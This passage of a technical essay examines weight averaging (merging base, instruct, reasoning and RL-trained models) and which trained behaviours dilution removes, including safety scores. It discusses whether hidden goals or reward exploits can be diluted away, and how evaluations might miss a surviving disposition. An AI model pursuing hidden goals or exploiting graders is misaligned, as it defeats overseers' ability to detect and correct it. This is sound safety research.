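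### Which trained behaviours go first

A mixture with only 10% of the base model in it shows what dilution removes first. If every effect of post-training shrank in proportion, a tenth of each would be gone. The actual shares, calculated from the results of Hu and colleagues, are very different:

| Share undone at λ = 0.9 | Damage to calibration (MMLU-Pro) | Gain in instruction following | Gain in hard mathematics | Gain in ToxiGen safety score |
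|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 20% | 2% | 2% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31% | 5% | 0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 35% | 50% | 110% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 52% | 33% | – |

ToxiGen is a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, some hateful and some harmless. Gemma-3-12B's safety score on it falls from 86 to 58 at λ = 0.9, while its IFEval score barely moves, so a test of instruction following alone would miss the change. By λ = 0.5 the safety score has fallen to the base model's 43. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score drops slightly below its base model's straight away, which is why its figure is 110%.

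The drop in the ToxiGen score does not necessarily mean that the diluted model is more inclined to write something hateful. Hu and colleagues describe the test as a measure of toxic generation, but the evaluation software they used normally runs ToxiGen as a classification task, in which the model labels each statement as hateful or not. The diluted model could have become worse at recognising hateful statements, or it could merely lean towards one label. Gemma's score is exactly 43.2 at every λ from 0 to 0.3, as one would expect if it gave every statement the same label.

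Models also differ in what they lose first. In Gemma-3-12B, the safety score drops first and skills decline very little. Llama-3.1-8B has the best calibration result, with nearly all of its overconfidence gone at λ = 0.9, but it also loses half of its gain in instruction following, which makes it one of the worst cases for usefulness.

One likely reason is that the scores differ in how they respond to the same small change. ECE shifts with every change in the model's probabilities. The IFEval and mathematics scores shift only when the change is large enough to produce a different response, and a yes-or-no label can flip after a very small change if the two options were nearly tied. If so, dilution first removes the behaviors that take the smallest change to alter, which need not be the ones training instilled most weakly. Some of the irregularity may also come from the measurement. With plain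 averaging, Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score falls from 50% at λ = 0.5 to 33% at 0.6, then rises to 57% at 0.9, although its other scores change smoothly.

Mixing models can also affect refusals irregularly. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted parts of safety-trained models into counterparts without safety training and found that adding more of these parts sometimes made the models refuse fewer malicious prompts.

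These tests had the models answer questions, solve problems and follow formatting instructions. None measured a goal, and none included a long task with tools or a grader that the mixtures could exploit. The uneven losses still matter to anyone hoping to dilute a goal away, because how fast one trained behaviour fades is a poor guide to how fast another will, as with the mild preference and the heavily rewarded exploit in the previous section.

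Hu and colleagues acknowledge the risk to safety training but call the base model the "safety floor". They argue that anyone can already download it, so a mixture adds no new risk and is inherently at least as safe. Their own results don't fully support this. All nine Qwen mixtures score between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, below the base model's 60.3. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge where a lower score is safer, the Qwen mixtures reach 62.5%, compared with 60.8% for the base model and 58.4% for the instruction-tuned one. These gaps are small, and the WMDP gap may just reflect the accuracy gain also seen on MMLU-Pro.

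A more serious objection is that base models are harder to misuse because they follow instructions so badly. At λ = 0.9, the Gemma mixture has lost two-thirds of its gain on ToxiGen but follows 76% of instructions, compared with 19% for the base model. The safety-floor argument is also little help to a company deciding whether to replace its chat model with a mixture, because the relevant comparison is then with the chat model. Hu and colleagues themselves advise rigorous safety testing before anyone deploys a merged model.

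### Temperature scaling, a remedy that leaves the weights alone

There is a much simpler way to reduce overconfidence. A language model computes a score for each possible next token, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

The temperature T is 1 by default, and raising it moves the probabilities closer together. With two options whose logits differ by 4, the model's confidence in the likelier one is 98% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 2. Temperature scaling means choosing the T at which confidence best matches accuracy on a set of questions with known answers, then using that T for new questions.

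Hu and colleagues give three reasons for preferring merging to temperature scaling. Temperature scaling can't make a model more accurate, because dividing all the logits by the same number never changes their order. It also needs labelled questions for each task, and it doesn't improve open-ended writing. These reasons are reasonable, but the researchers didn't compare the two methods on calibration.

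*EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) allows such a comparison. Yeom, Sok and colleagues trained six Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models on mathematics with STaR, in which a model generates solutions and trains on those that reach the right answer, similar to the rejection sampling that Lin and colleagues used. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. In Qwen-3-4B, STaR raised the ECE from 0.09 to 0.27. Merging with the starting model lowered it to 0.24, and temperature scaling, tuned on 500 held-out problems, lowered it to 0.15.

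Temperature scaling alone gave a lower ECE than merging alone in all six models, even though Yeom and colleagues picked the best λ for each merge. Merging improved accuracy in four of the six, most in Qwen-3-1.7B, where it rose from 38% to 42%, and reduced it in the other two. STaR had hardly changed the ECE of the three Llama models, so there was little damage for merging to undo. These results are much weaker than those for Gemma-3, which suggests that merging restores calibration mainly where post-training did a lot of harm.

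Merging followed by temperature scaling gave the STaR-trained Qwen-3-1.7B an ECE of 0.07, compared with 0.10 for temperature scaling alone, but for Qwen-3-4B the combination did slightly worse than temperature scaling alone. A third option is to retrain the model with a calibration objective, as *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) does for models tuned with RLHF or DPO.

Temperature scaling also shows that a good ECE is weak evidence about the rest of a model. It can correct much of the overconfidence by changing a single number, without changing the weights RL produced. If the model always picks its most probable token, its responses stay the same.

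### Restoring variety

Overconfidence and repetitiveness are closely related, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will give that answer nearly every time. Hu and colleagues tested variety with NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts scored on distinctness (the number of different ideas among a model's responses) and utility (which combines novelty with quality). The instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B repeated itself, while the base model gave varied but unfocused responses. Some mixtures of the two achieved a better combination of distinctness and utility than a linear trade-off between them would give.

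The result was similar on SimBench, which measures how well a model predicts the spread of responses that groups of people give in surveys and behavioural experiments. The best mixture scored 20.4, against 18.2 for the instruction-tuned model and 7.7 for the base model. A model can't do well on this task by putting all its probability on one answer, so calibration ought to help.

Dang and colleagues studied the loss of variety in a more controlled setting, where both checkpoints came from the same SFT run. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B on 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems for ten passes through the data. Single-attempt accuracy rose throughout, but pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, peaked early for k = 4 and k = 32 and then fell. The models were concentrating on a single line of reasoning for each problem, which helps when that line is right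 but makes further attempts useless when it is wrong.

They then averaged each later checkpoint equally with the one from the end of the first pass. In the averaged models, both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k kept rising as the later checkpoint received more training. Averaging also helped when a vote or a reward model picked one answer out of many. On a set of 500 competition problems, the averaged Gemma model did 5–7% better than the final SFT checkpoint, and the gap widened as the number of samples grew. For a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaging improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k after SFT on 114,000 general reasoning examples. That test was a single competition with 30 problems, so the result is less certain.

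The mathematics of pass@k explains why a more accurate model can do worse with many attempts. If p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. For k of at least 2, the average of this over all problems is at least the average of (1 − p)² raised to the power k/2. The average of (1 − p)² is in turn the square of the average error plus the variance of p across problems. Therefore

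average pass@k ≤ 1 − [(average error)² + variance of p]^(k/2)

Dang and colleagues call the average error the bias. A model can lower its bias and still score lower on pass@k if its variance grows enough, which happens when the model solves some problems every time and others never. In the earlier example of two models that both average 50% with one attempt, the varied model has zero variance because it solves each problem half the time. The formula gives it an upper limit of 94% for four attempts, which it reaches. The model that always solves one problem and never the other has a variance of 0.25 and an upper limit of 75%, but it reaches only 50%.

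Raising the sampling temperature makes answers more varied and reduces the variance, but it also increases the bias, because it makes unlikely tokens more probable everywhere, including in the middle of a calculation where only one token is correct. Dang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.7 to 1.6, and the ordinary SFT checkpoints did not reach the pass@k of the final averaged model at any of them. Averaging reduced bias and variance together. Adjusting the temperature can reproduce averaging's effect on ECE, but not this joint reduction.

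A repetitive model may still be able to produce other answers. For one of the small models, the best ordinary sampling methods reached a pass@4 of about 67%. If one could read off the model's four most probable distinct answers instead of sampling, it would reach 83%. Many correct answers remained but were too improbable to turn up in four attempts. The trace test is meant to detect remaining answers like these.

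Dang and colleagues continued training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The averaged model reached higher accuracy with less data than either the final SFT checkpoint or an early one. The final checkpoint improved slowly because it sampled too few different solutions. Neither of the checkpoints that were averaged had been through RL, so these experiments don't show that averaging can restore variety that RL removed.

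As in WARP, averaging prepared the model well for more RL. That could be a drawback if the aim is to keep a model from pursuing reward, because a model that samples more widely should find both correct solutions and flaws in the grader sooner. These experiments couldn't reveal the second effect because they checked the final answers to mathematics problems, which leaves little room for exploits.

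## Interpolating between reasoning and non-reasoning models

Accuracy and calibration can change without it being clear which behaviour changed. Trained behaviour is much easier to observe in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. In it, they try an approach, check it and often start again. An opening and a closing tag separate this text from the answer. Some developers release a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model with the same architecture, so anyone can average their weights and see how the reasoning behaviour fades. From here on, λ is the reasoning model's share of the average.

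Most of the people who ran these experiments wanted to save computation. Long chains of thought are slow and expensive, and a mixture might reason nearly as well in fewer tokens. The results are also relevant to dispositions, because they show what happens to a strongly trained habit as the reasoning model's share of the average shrinks. An important limitation is that in the two main cases the non-reasoning model is a finished assistant with its own post-training, so averaging it with a reasoning model doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

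### The DeepSeek Chimera

Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) at TNG Technology Consulting, a German company, merged two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, a reasoning model trained with RL, and V3-0324, a general assistant that answers without a marked thinking stage. *Assembly of Experts* describes two ways of averaging the models' weights, both of which depend on how the models are built.

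Both models have 671 billion parameters but use only 37 billion for each token. In 58 of the 61 layers, a router picks 8 of 256 small subnetworks, called routed experts, to process the token. Other parts process every token, including the attention blocks, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and the shared experts. A full merge averages all the tensors, the blocks of numbers that hold the weights. An expert merge averages only the routed experts and keeps everything else from V3-0324, including the router. An expert merge at λ = 1 is therefore V3-0324 with R1's routed experts, rather than R1 itself.

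To score the mixtures, Klagges and colleagues averaged the results on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and the 2024 problems of AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. The score tended to rise smoothly with R1's share, and none of the mixtures was broken. By contrast, mixtures usually wrote the closing tag if R1's share was at least 0.504 and usually omitted it otherwise. Output length also rose steeply near an equal mix. The expert merges had nearly the same threshold for the tag but wrote much less.

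They began every answer with the opening thinking tag themselves and counted how often the model later wrote the closing one. The threshold at 0.504 is therefore the point at which mixtures start to mark the end of their thinking. We can't infer from it the share at which a mixture would begin to think without being given the opening tag.

TNG also tried averaging R1 and V3-0324 equally on only the tensors where they differed most, leaving the rest at V3-0324's values. As they raised the difference required for a tensor to be included, most of the shared experts dropped out of the merge, followed by the attention blocks. Outputs got steadily shorter, but the score held up until R1's routed experts began to drop out too. This suggested combining all of R1's routed experts with V3-0324's other weights. TNG released that combination as DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, which reasons roughly as well as R1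 and uses about 40% fewer output tokens.

The Chimera combines whole tensors from its parent models rather than averaging them. It kept most of R1's accuracy while losing much of its wordiness, which shows that a skill and a habit can be separated even if a model acquired them together. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove a disposition and keep a skill. But TNG found the right parts by building many mixtures and measuring the accuracy and output length of each, and nobody can run that search for a disposition they don't know how to measure.

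### Qwen3's Instruct and Thinking models

Alibaba's Qwen3 family includes matching pairs of a non-reasoning model, called Instruct, and a reasoning model, called Thinking. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, merged the pairs with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. They had reason to expect failure, because the two models in each pair are far apart. They measured the distance as

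relative distance = length of (Thinking weights − Instruct weights) ÷ length of Instruct weights

The models in the smaller pair were 7.9% apart, and those in the larger pair were 3.8% apart. In two pairs that other researchers had merged successfully, the models were only about 0.6% apart.

The difference was also dense, meaning it was spread over nearly all the weights. Some fine-tuned models still work after a random 99% of their weight changes are deleted and the rest are scaled up to compensate. But when Lan and colleagues deleted only half of the differences between the Qwen3 models, the resulting model lost nearly all its ability to use language.

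Plain averaging worked anyway. Lan and colleagues tested seven published merging methods on three mathematics competitions, a science test and a creative writing test, and no method was clearly best. Even three arbitrary recipes, such as copying over only the weights that differed most, produced working models. Creative writing got worse at some values of λ, mainly because the merged models combined the formats of the two parent models.

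Accuracy and output length rose slowly with λ at first, then jumped between about 0.6 and 0.7. Lan and colleagues retested this range in steps of 0.01, repeating each test 20 times. For the 30B models, most of the gain on AIME 2024 came between 0.60 and 0.63. On the harder AIME 2025, it came between 0.61 and 0.65. On HMMT 2025, which is harder still, accuracy only began to improve substantially at about 0.69. The 4B models showed a similar pattern.

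Some mixtures were better than the Thinking model itself. The 4B mixture at λ = 0.8 and the 30B mixture at λ = 0.7 were more accurate and also used fewer tokens. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, averaged the same models and give exact figures. These are their results for the 4B pair on AIME 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions:

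| λ | AIME accuracy | AIME answers with closing tag | GPQA accuracy | GPQA answers with closing tag | GPQA tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 46.6% | 0% | 41.3% | 0% | 570 |
| 0.2 | 52.2% | 0% | 48.9% | 0% | 1,107 |
| 0.4 | 55.8% | 1% | 61.3% | 4% | 5,634 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 60% | 64.5% | 66% | 7,548 |
| 0.6 | 71.0% | 100% | 66.2% | 100% | 8,769 |
| 0.8 | 80.5% | 100% | 66.2% | 100% | 8,427 |
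| 1 (Thinking) | 80.4% | 100% | 65.8% | 100% | 9,114 |

At λ = 0.8, the mixture matches the Thinking model's accuracy on AIME while using 23% fewer tokens. The token saving is much more convincing than the accuracy gain of 0.1 percentage points.

The row for λ = 0.4 is the most informative for anyone trying to dilute a behaviour away. The mixture's GPQA answers are ten times as long as the Instruct model's, and it keeps 82% of the Thinking model's advantage in accuracy. Only 4% of the answers contain the closing tag, so counting tags would greatly understate how much of the reasoning habit remains. In one example, the same mixture was asked to pick one of three phrases to say whether it considered itself smart. It deliberated at length about what the user wanted, as the Thinking model did, but then wrote a marker that normally opens a tool call in place of the closing tag.

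The 30B pair shows this even more clearly. At λ = 0.5, only 1.5% of the mixture's answers had the closing tag, but the mixture scored 69.8% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 69.1% for the Thinking model and 55.7% for the Instruct model. It kept almost all of the behaviour that the tag normally accompanies.

Averaging can also produce a model that performs worse than both of the originals. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, the 4B Instruct model scored 83.5% and the Thinking model 86.6%, but the mixture at λ = 0.5 scored only 68.8%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to longer answers breaking the length limits in some instructions. Another likely cause is reasoning that the model never marked as finished, which a grader would treat as part of the answer.

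The two groups also disagree about where the jump is. In Wu and colleagues' figures, the 4B model's AIME accuracy rises fastest between 0.4 and 0.8, and the tag appears between 0.4 and 0.6. Lan and colleagues put the jump in performance between 0.6 and 0.7. Both groups averaged the same weights with the same formula, so the difference probably comes from how they ran and scored the tests. A threshold found on one evaluation is therefore a poor guide to where the behaviour will disappear on another.

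### Is the path smooth or abrupt?

*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) mixed the same 4B pair but describes the path as smooth and predictable. Accuracy and output length both increased steadily as λ rose to 0.9. The main direction of variation in the network's internal activity at the opening tag also tracked λ, with a correlation of 0.974. *MI-Distillation* (2026) found a similar pattern in the text itself, by comparing numerical representations of the content of reasoning texts from different mixtures. Neighbouring values of λ gave similar texts, and the texts shifted gradually from one parent's style to the other's. This smoothness may not extend to tool-using agents, for which *M2A* (2026) found that standard merging gave discontinuous and unreliable control.

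But the tag also appeared abruptly in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Averaged over five mathematics tests, it was in 0% of answers at λ = 0.3, 64% at λ = 0.5 and 100% at λ = 0.7. So the findings disagree less than they seem to. Internal activity and average accuracy can change gradually while a particular output appears abruptly, as Klagges and colleagues also saw in the DeepSeek models.

Yang and colleagues support their picture with a proof that accuracy never falls as λ rises. The proof assumes that the Thinking model is at least as good on every question, and that accuracy strays from a straight line only slowly. Together, these assumptions imply that average accuracy never rises more than twice as fast as a straight line between the parents. In the AIME figures from Wu and colleagues, it rises 2.2 times as fast between λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6. The proof's conclusion also fails in the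 data of Yang and colleagues, where the mixture at λ = 0.7 scored 89.9% and the Thinking model scored 88.2%. The theorem is valid, but it can't rule out thresholds because it largely assumes the smoothness in question.

A steady change in log-odds could explain why the tag appears so abruptly, without anything strange happening inside the network. On AIME, the tag's frequency rose from 1.4% at λ = 0.4 to 59.6% at λ = 0.5, or from −4.3 to +0.4 in log-odds. At that rate, the log-odds would change by about 46 over the whole path, which is plausible for two parents where one almost never writes the tag and the other almost always does. Going from 1% to 99% takes a change of only 9.2, so almost all of the visible change would fit into a fifth of the path.

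The heavily rewarded exploit in the earlier table of ideal policies followed the same arithmetic. Dilution appears to have no effect on such a behaviour at first, but then the behaviour disappears over a short range of λ.

### A toy calculation

There is another way for a gradual change to produce a threshold, and it works even when the underlying behaviour changes fairly gently. The following calculation is purely illustrative, with invented numbers. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1% of single steps in the earlier model and 99% in the later one, and that its log-odds move linearly with λ:

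log-odds at λ = −4.6 + 9.2 · λ

Suppose also that the behaviour has a visible result only if the model shows it at every step of a task. If the model shows it at each step independently with probability p, a task of n steps produces the result with probability pⁿ.

| λ | One step | 5 steps in a row | 20 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | practically 0% |
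| 0.6 | 71% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 86% | 48% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 74% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 88% | 61% |
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

At λ = 0.7 the behaviour occurs in 86% of single steps, but a task that needs it in 20 consecutive steps succeeds only 5% of the time. That task succeeds 29% of the time at λ = 0.8 and 82% at λ = 1. Longer tasks need a higher λ to reach a 50% success rate. A single step reaches it at λ = 0.5, five steps at about 0.71 and twenty at about 0.86.

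This fits what Lan and colleagues found on harder competitions, whose problems presumably need longer chains of correct steps. It also fits most of the results for another pair that Yang and colleagues mixed, a 7B mathematics model and a DeepSeek reasoning model with the same architecture. At λ = 0.3, the mixture had 88% of the reasoning model's advantage on school mathematics (GSM8K), 73% on harder problems (MATH-500), 33% on the AMC competition and 14% on AIME 2024. AIME 2025 is an exception at 50%, but that figure isn't very reliable because the test has only 30 problems.

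Suppose the behaviour is unwanted, such as working towards a hidden goal over a long task. An evaluator who watches ten 20-step runs of the model at λ = 0.7 has a 59% chance of seeing no successful run. They might well conclude that dilution had removed the disposition, although the model still acts on it at most steps. A little more training in the same direction, or a shorter task, would bring back successful runs. Measuring the probability of the behaviour at each step, as in the trace test, would reveal the problem immediately.

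The opposite happens if a single bad step is enough to do harm. At λ = 0.2 the behaviour occurs in only 6% of steps, but 71% of 20-step runs contain it at least once. A single-step test would therefore make a disposition that needs persistence look worse than it is over a long task, and one that needs only a single opportunity look better.

Both assumptions are simplifications. Real steps aren't independent, because a model that has begun a plan is more likely to continue it, and a reasoning model can notice a mistake and go back. Either effect would make the threshold less sharp. Some direct evidence supports the linear log-odds, but it comes from checkpoints within one RL run, not from merged models.

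### Different shares for different parts and different questions

Using one λ for the whole network may be crude, as Lin and colleagues found when they averaged a chat model's layers separately. In reasoning models, the type of block matters as well as the layer. Each layer of the 4B Qwen3 models has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Wu and colleagues repeated the merge at λ = 0.8 but left one type of block at the Instruct model's values. When they left the feed-forward blocks unmerged, the share of AIME answers with a closing tag fell from nearly 100% to under 1%. When they left the attention blocks unmerged, 99.9% of answers still had the tag, but accuracy fell from 80% to 71%.

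They also merged only some of the layers. Merging the last two-thirds kept the tag in every answer, but merging only the first, middle or last third produced it in 0%, 11% and 31% of answers, respectively. The behavior therefore isn't confined to any one third, which is consistent with the dense difference that Lan and colleagues measured.

*GRIP* (So, Wu and Lin, 2026) found an even stronger contrast between feed-forward and attention blocks. It varied the Thinking model's share in one type of block from 0 to 1 and kept everything else at an equal mix. Raising the share in the feed-forward blocks increased average accuracy on five tests from 61% to a peak of 78% and made outputs 178% longer. Raising it in the attention blocks kept accuracy between 69% and 72% and made outputs only 26% longer.

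They then used RL to choose 74 separate shares, nearly all of them for individual attention and feed-forward blocks, without changing either parent's weights. All the shares started at 0.8. The mixture generated answers to mathematics problems and earned reward for correct ones, with more reward for shorter answers. After 750 training steps, the shares differed widely between blocks. The mixture's outputs were 27% shorter than the Thinking model's, and its average accuracy was about the same, at 76.5%. Accuracy did fall on some tasks, including coding, where it dropped from 56.0% to 51.4%. An evolutionary search over the same 74 shares reached an average accuracy of only 70.1%.

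Like Lin and colleagues' way of choosing proportions, this approach would preserve an exploit that earned reward. But if the reward penalised a known disposition, the same method might find a mixture that weakens that disposition with little loss of skill. The tests by So and colleagues covered only accuracy and length in 4B models.

Yang and colleagues instead change λ for each question, so that the model reasons at length only when it needs to. One of their two methods trains a small model to predict which λ will give a correct answer most cheaply. The other needs no training. It asks each parent for an immediate answer and records the parents' confidence, c_I for Instruct and c_T for Thinking. It then computes

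S = 1 − (c_I + c_T) ÷ 2 + |c_I − c_T|

λ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(S − 0.3) ÷ 0.3))

S is large when the parents' confidence is low or differs between them. For example, λ is 0.30 if both are 95% confident, and 0.76 if Instruct is 50% confident and Thinking is 80% confident.

For the 4B pair, the Thinking model alone averaged 88.2% accuracy over the five mathematics tests. The confidence method averaged 90.7% with 40% fewer tokens, and the trained method averaged 91.6% with 29% fewer. The improvement over a good fixed mixture is smaller, since using λ = 0.7 for every question gave 89.9% with 27% fewer tokens than the Thinking model.

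A λ that depends on the question would make it harder to check whether dilution has removed a disposition. An evaluation with easy prompts would mostly test mixtures close to the Instruct model, but a user with a difficult task would get a mixture much closer to the Thinking model. The system could pass the standard test and fail the transfer test just because the two tests were run on different weights.

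### Does averaging roll training back?

Lan and colleagues propose a single explanation for their results, which is that averaging approximates an intermediate checkpoint on a continuous training path from the Instruct model to the Thinking model. On this view, lowering λ rolls training back.

The hypothesis would explain why the mixtures work, since every checkpoint on a normal training path is a working model. The jump would occur because an ability appears suddenly during training, which tends to happen later for harder tasks. The hypothesis would also explain how a mixture can beat the Thinking model. If accuracy levelled off midway through training while answers kept getting longer, going back to a slightly earlier point would reduce token use without lowering accuracy.

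However, the jump is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In the toy calculation, a threshold appears, and comes later on longer tasks, simply because success depends on many steps. The same would happen on almost any path along which the model gradually becomes more reliable, even one that training never followed. The better mixtures would also fit Lin and colleagues' idea about combining partly different models.

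The best support comes from research on RL itself. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) saved checkpoints throughout RL runs with automatically checked answers. They fitted a straight line to each weight's values over time and computed R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. In their main experiment, R² was above 0.7 for over 70% of weights. The log-probabilities that the model gave to tokens in a fixed set of texts changed about as linearly. The pattern held across 13 settings, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and several RL algorithms. In SFT on the same base model, R² was mostly around 0.4.

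Their explanation is that the reward is a very noisy signal. Every token gets the same credit, based on whether the final answer is right, including good steps in failed solutions and bad steps in successful ones. Over many updates, most of these errors cancel out, leaving a steady push in nearly the same direction, towards patterns that are common in successful answers. The path stayed about as straight with a learning rate ten times as high and with a simpler optimiser, so small updates and the choice of optimiser don't explain the result. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports an even straighter path after reducing each tensor's change to its main direction, with an R² above 0.98 for most tensors. However, it also cites research arguing that this path need not be straight.

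If RL moves the weights along a nearly straight line, averaging the start and end weights should come close to a real intermediate checkpoint. This is a good reason to expect rolling back to work for a single RL run, and a weaker one for SFT. The result for log-probabilities also gives some support to the toy calculation, since log-probabilities and log-odds are nearly the same for unlikely tokens.

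An R² of 0.7 is still compatible with some curved paths, and these could matter a great deal for dispositions. Suppose a model discovers an exploit only in the last tenth of an RL run, through changes to a small set of weights that happen only then. The real checkpoint from halfway through training contains none of that change, but an average at λ = 0.5 contains half of it. Loading an earlier checkpoint would therefore be much safer than averaging with one if the disposition appears late. A mostly straight path does little to rule this out, because the weights responsible for a rare exploit could easily be among the minority that don't fit the line.

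The larger problem is that neither the DeepSeek pair nor the Qwen3 pairs are the start and end of one training run. Lan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Alibaba's method differed from the path they imagine. V3-0324 can't be an earlier checkpoint of R1, because DeepSeek released it in March 2025, two months after R1. Klagges and colleagues treat both as descendants of the original DeepSeek-V3, and describe V3-0324 as an improved version with broader skills, especially in coding, structured output and tool use. They don't say whether its post-training included RL. Wu and colleagues describe the Qwen3 Instruct and Thinking models as separately post-trained specialists, but don't say which stages used RL. The non-reasoning models could have had a good deal of RL themselves.

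Wu and colleagues measured the distances between the 4B models' weights, where a smaller number means more similar weights. Instruct and Thinking were 0.027 apart, while the base model was 0.056 from Instruct and 0.064 from Thinking. The two assistants apparently share much of what separates them from the base model. Averaging them can't remove what they share, so any unwanted disposition that both had learned would remain at every λ. The difference between Instruct and Thinking is also dense, which looks unlike the sparse changes in Hoy and colleagues' RL run, so much of it may come from supervised training.

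Wu and colleagues ran one merge that comes closer to undoing all post-training. They averaged the 4B Thinking model with the true base model instead of the Instruct model, again at λ = 0.8, so the base model made up a fifth of the average. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was 67.7%, compared with 80.4% for the undiluted Thinking model, but the closing tag, the most visible trained habit, still appeared in 100% of answers. The merged model solved 93% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, slightly more than the Thinking model's 90%, so it had become less reliable without losing the ability to find solutions. This is only one mixture, however, and the tag is a harmless habit.

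## Merging agents and other models trained by reinforcement learning

The reasoning merges leave open whether RL itself makes a behaviour hard to average away, because both parents had post-training of their own. Other researchers have compared RL with SFT more directly, though mostly by merging two specialists and not a specialist with its starting checkpoint. The two operations are related. If specialists A and B start from the same weights θ₀, and training changes those weights by δ_A and δ_B, their equal average is

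θ₀ + ½ δ_A + ½ δ_B

For skill A, this is dilution at λ = 0.5 plus the effect of half of B's training. A merged model can therefore lose a skill through dilution, because averaging shrank the change behind it, or because the other model's change conflicts with it.

### RL and SFT compared on five tasks

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, trained specialists in mathematics, coding, instruction following, ranking documents, and logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. They trained one Llama-3.1-8B specialist per task with SFT and another with GRPO. They then merged specialists of the same kind in pairs and averaged each one's score on its own task over all its merges. With plain averaging, the scores were:

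| | Mathematics | Coding | Instructions | Puzzles | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT specialist | 61.9 | 60.5 | 63.9 | 86.2 | 52.8 |
| SFT, merged | 52.0 | 56.0 | 49.2 | 30.8 | 51.6 |
| RL specialist | 64.6 | 65.6 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 55.7 |
| RL, merged | 62.1 | 61.7 | 84.4 | 37.8 | 54.4 |

The RL models lost 17% of their average score and the SFT models 26%. (The paper gives 22% for SFT, but its printed average for the unmerged models doesn't match their five scores.) The gap was wider with TIES, a method that discards the smallest changes and picks one sign where the remaining changes conflict, before combining them. RL also did better in models with 3, 8 and 24 billion parameters, and with two other RL algorithms.

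Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to conflicts between tasks. When they moved an SFT specialist's weights towards a merged model, its performance fell, but a move of the same length in a random direction did little harm. Neither move did much harm to the RL specialists. RL training had also changed the weights much less, by a length of 0.78 for mathematics, compared with 6.50 for SFT.

Part of their explanation is that RL pushes less as a model improves. In the simplest version, the algorithm multiplies each update by the answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that question. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model is right with probability p, then

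average size of the advantage = 2p(1 − p)

This is 0.5 when the model is right half the time, but only 0.095 when it is right 95% of the time. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which slows the decline but doesn't stop it. SFT gives each example full weight however often the model is right.

The comparison has a serious weakness, though. Before RL, Ren and colleagues gave the model an SFT warm-up on mathematics, coding and instruction following. The RL coding specialist could therefore already do some mathematics, and averaging it with the mathematics specialist did not dilute what both had learned in the warm-up. The losses on these three tasks may have been small more because of the warm-up than because of RL.

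The warm-up didn't include puzzles or ranking, so the RL models learned these skills from RL alone. The skills weren't much harder to average away than those learned through SFT. On ranking, averaging lowered the scores of both the RL and SFT models by 2.3%. On puzzles, it cut the RL score from 85.2 to 37.8, nearly as large a drop as for SFT.

The puzzle results also suggest that shrinking matters more than conflict. Ren and colleagues tried task arithmetic, which adds the two changes to the starting weights at a chosen strength. At a strength of 0.7, rather than the 0.5 used in plain averaging, the RL puzzle score was 60.7. Raising the strength also increases any conflict, so the score should have fallen if conflict had been the main problem.

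### How small and how sparse are RL's changes?

RL generally changes weights less than SFT does, but researchers disagree about how few weights it changes. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published checkpoints from before and after training. RL, which for them includes DPO, left 68.5% to 96% of weights practically unchanged, while SFT left 6% to 15% practically unchanged. The weights RL changed were spread across nearly all the layers. When they repeated a training run and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model.

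*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes much of this sparsity to rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 therefore looks unchanged until its updates add up to about 0.00008. At a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003, that takes about 26 steps in the same direction if each step moves the weight by the learning rate.

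*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that an update during RL of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model changed over 99.4% of the full-precision weights but under 1% of their rounded copies. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that the fixed tolerance Mukherjee and colleagues used is unreliable, because the smallest change bfloat16 can register depends on the size of the weight. With a corrected measure, RL still left more of the stored weights unchanged than SFT did, with 36% to 92% unchanged after RL and typically 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT.

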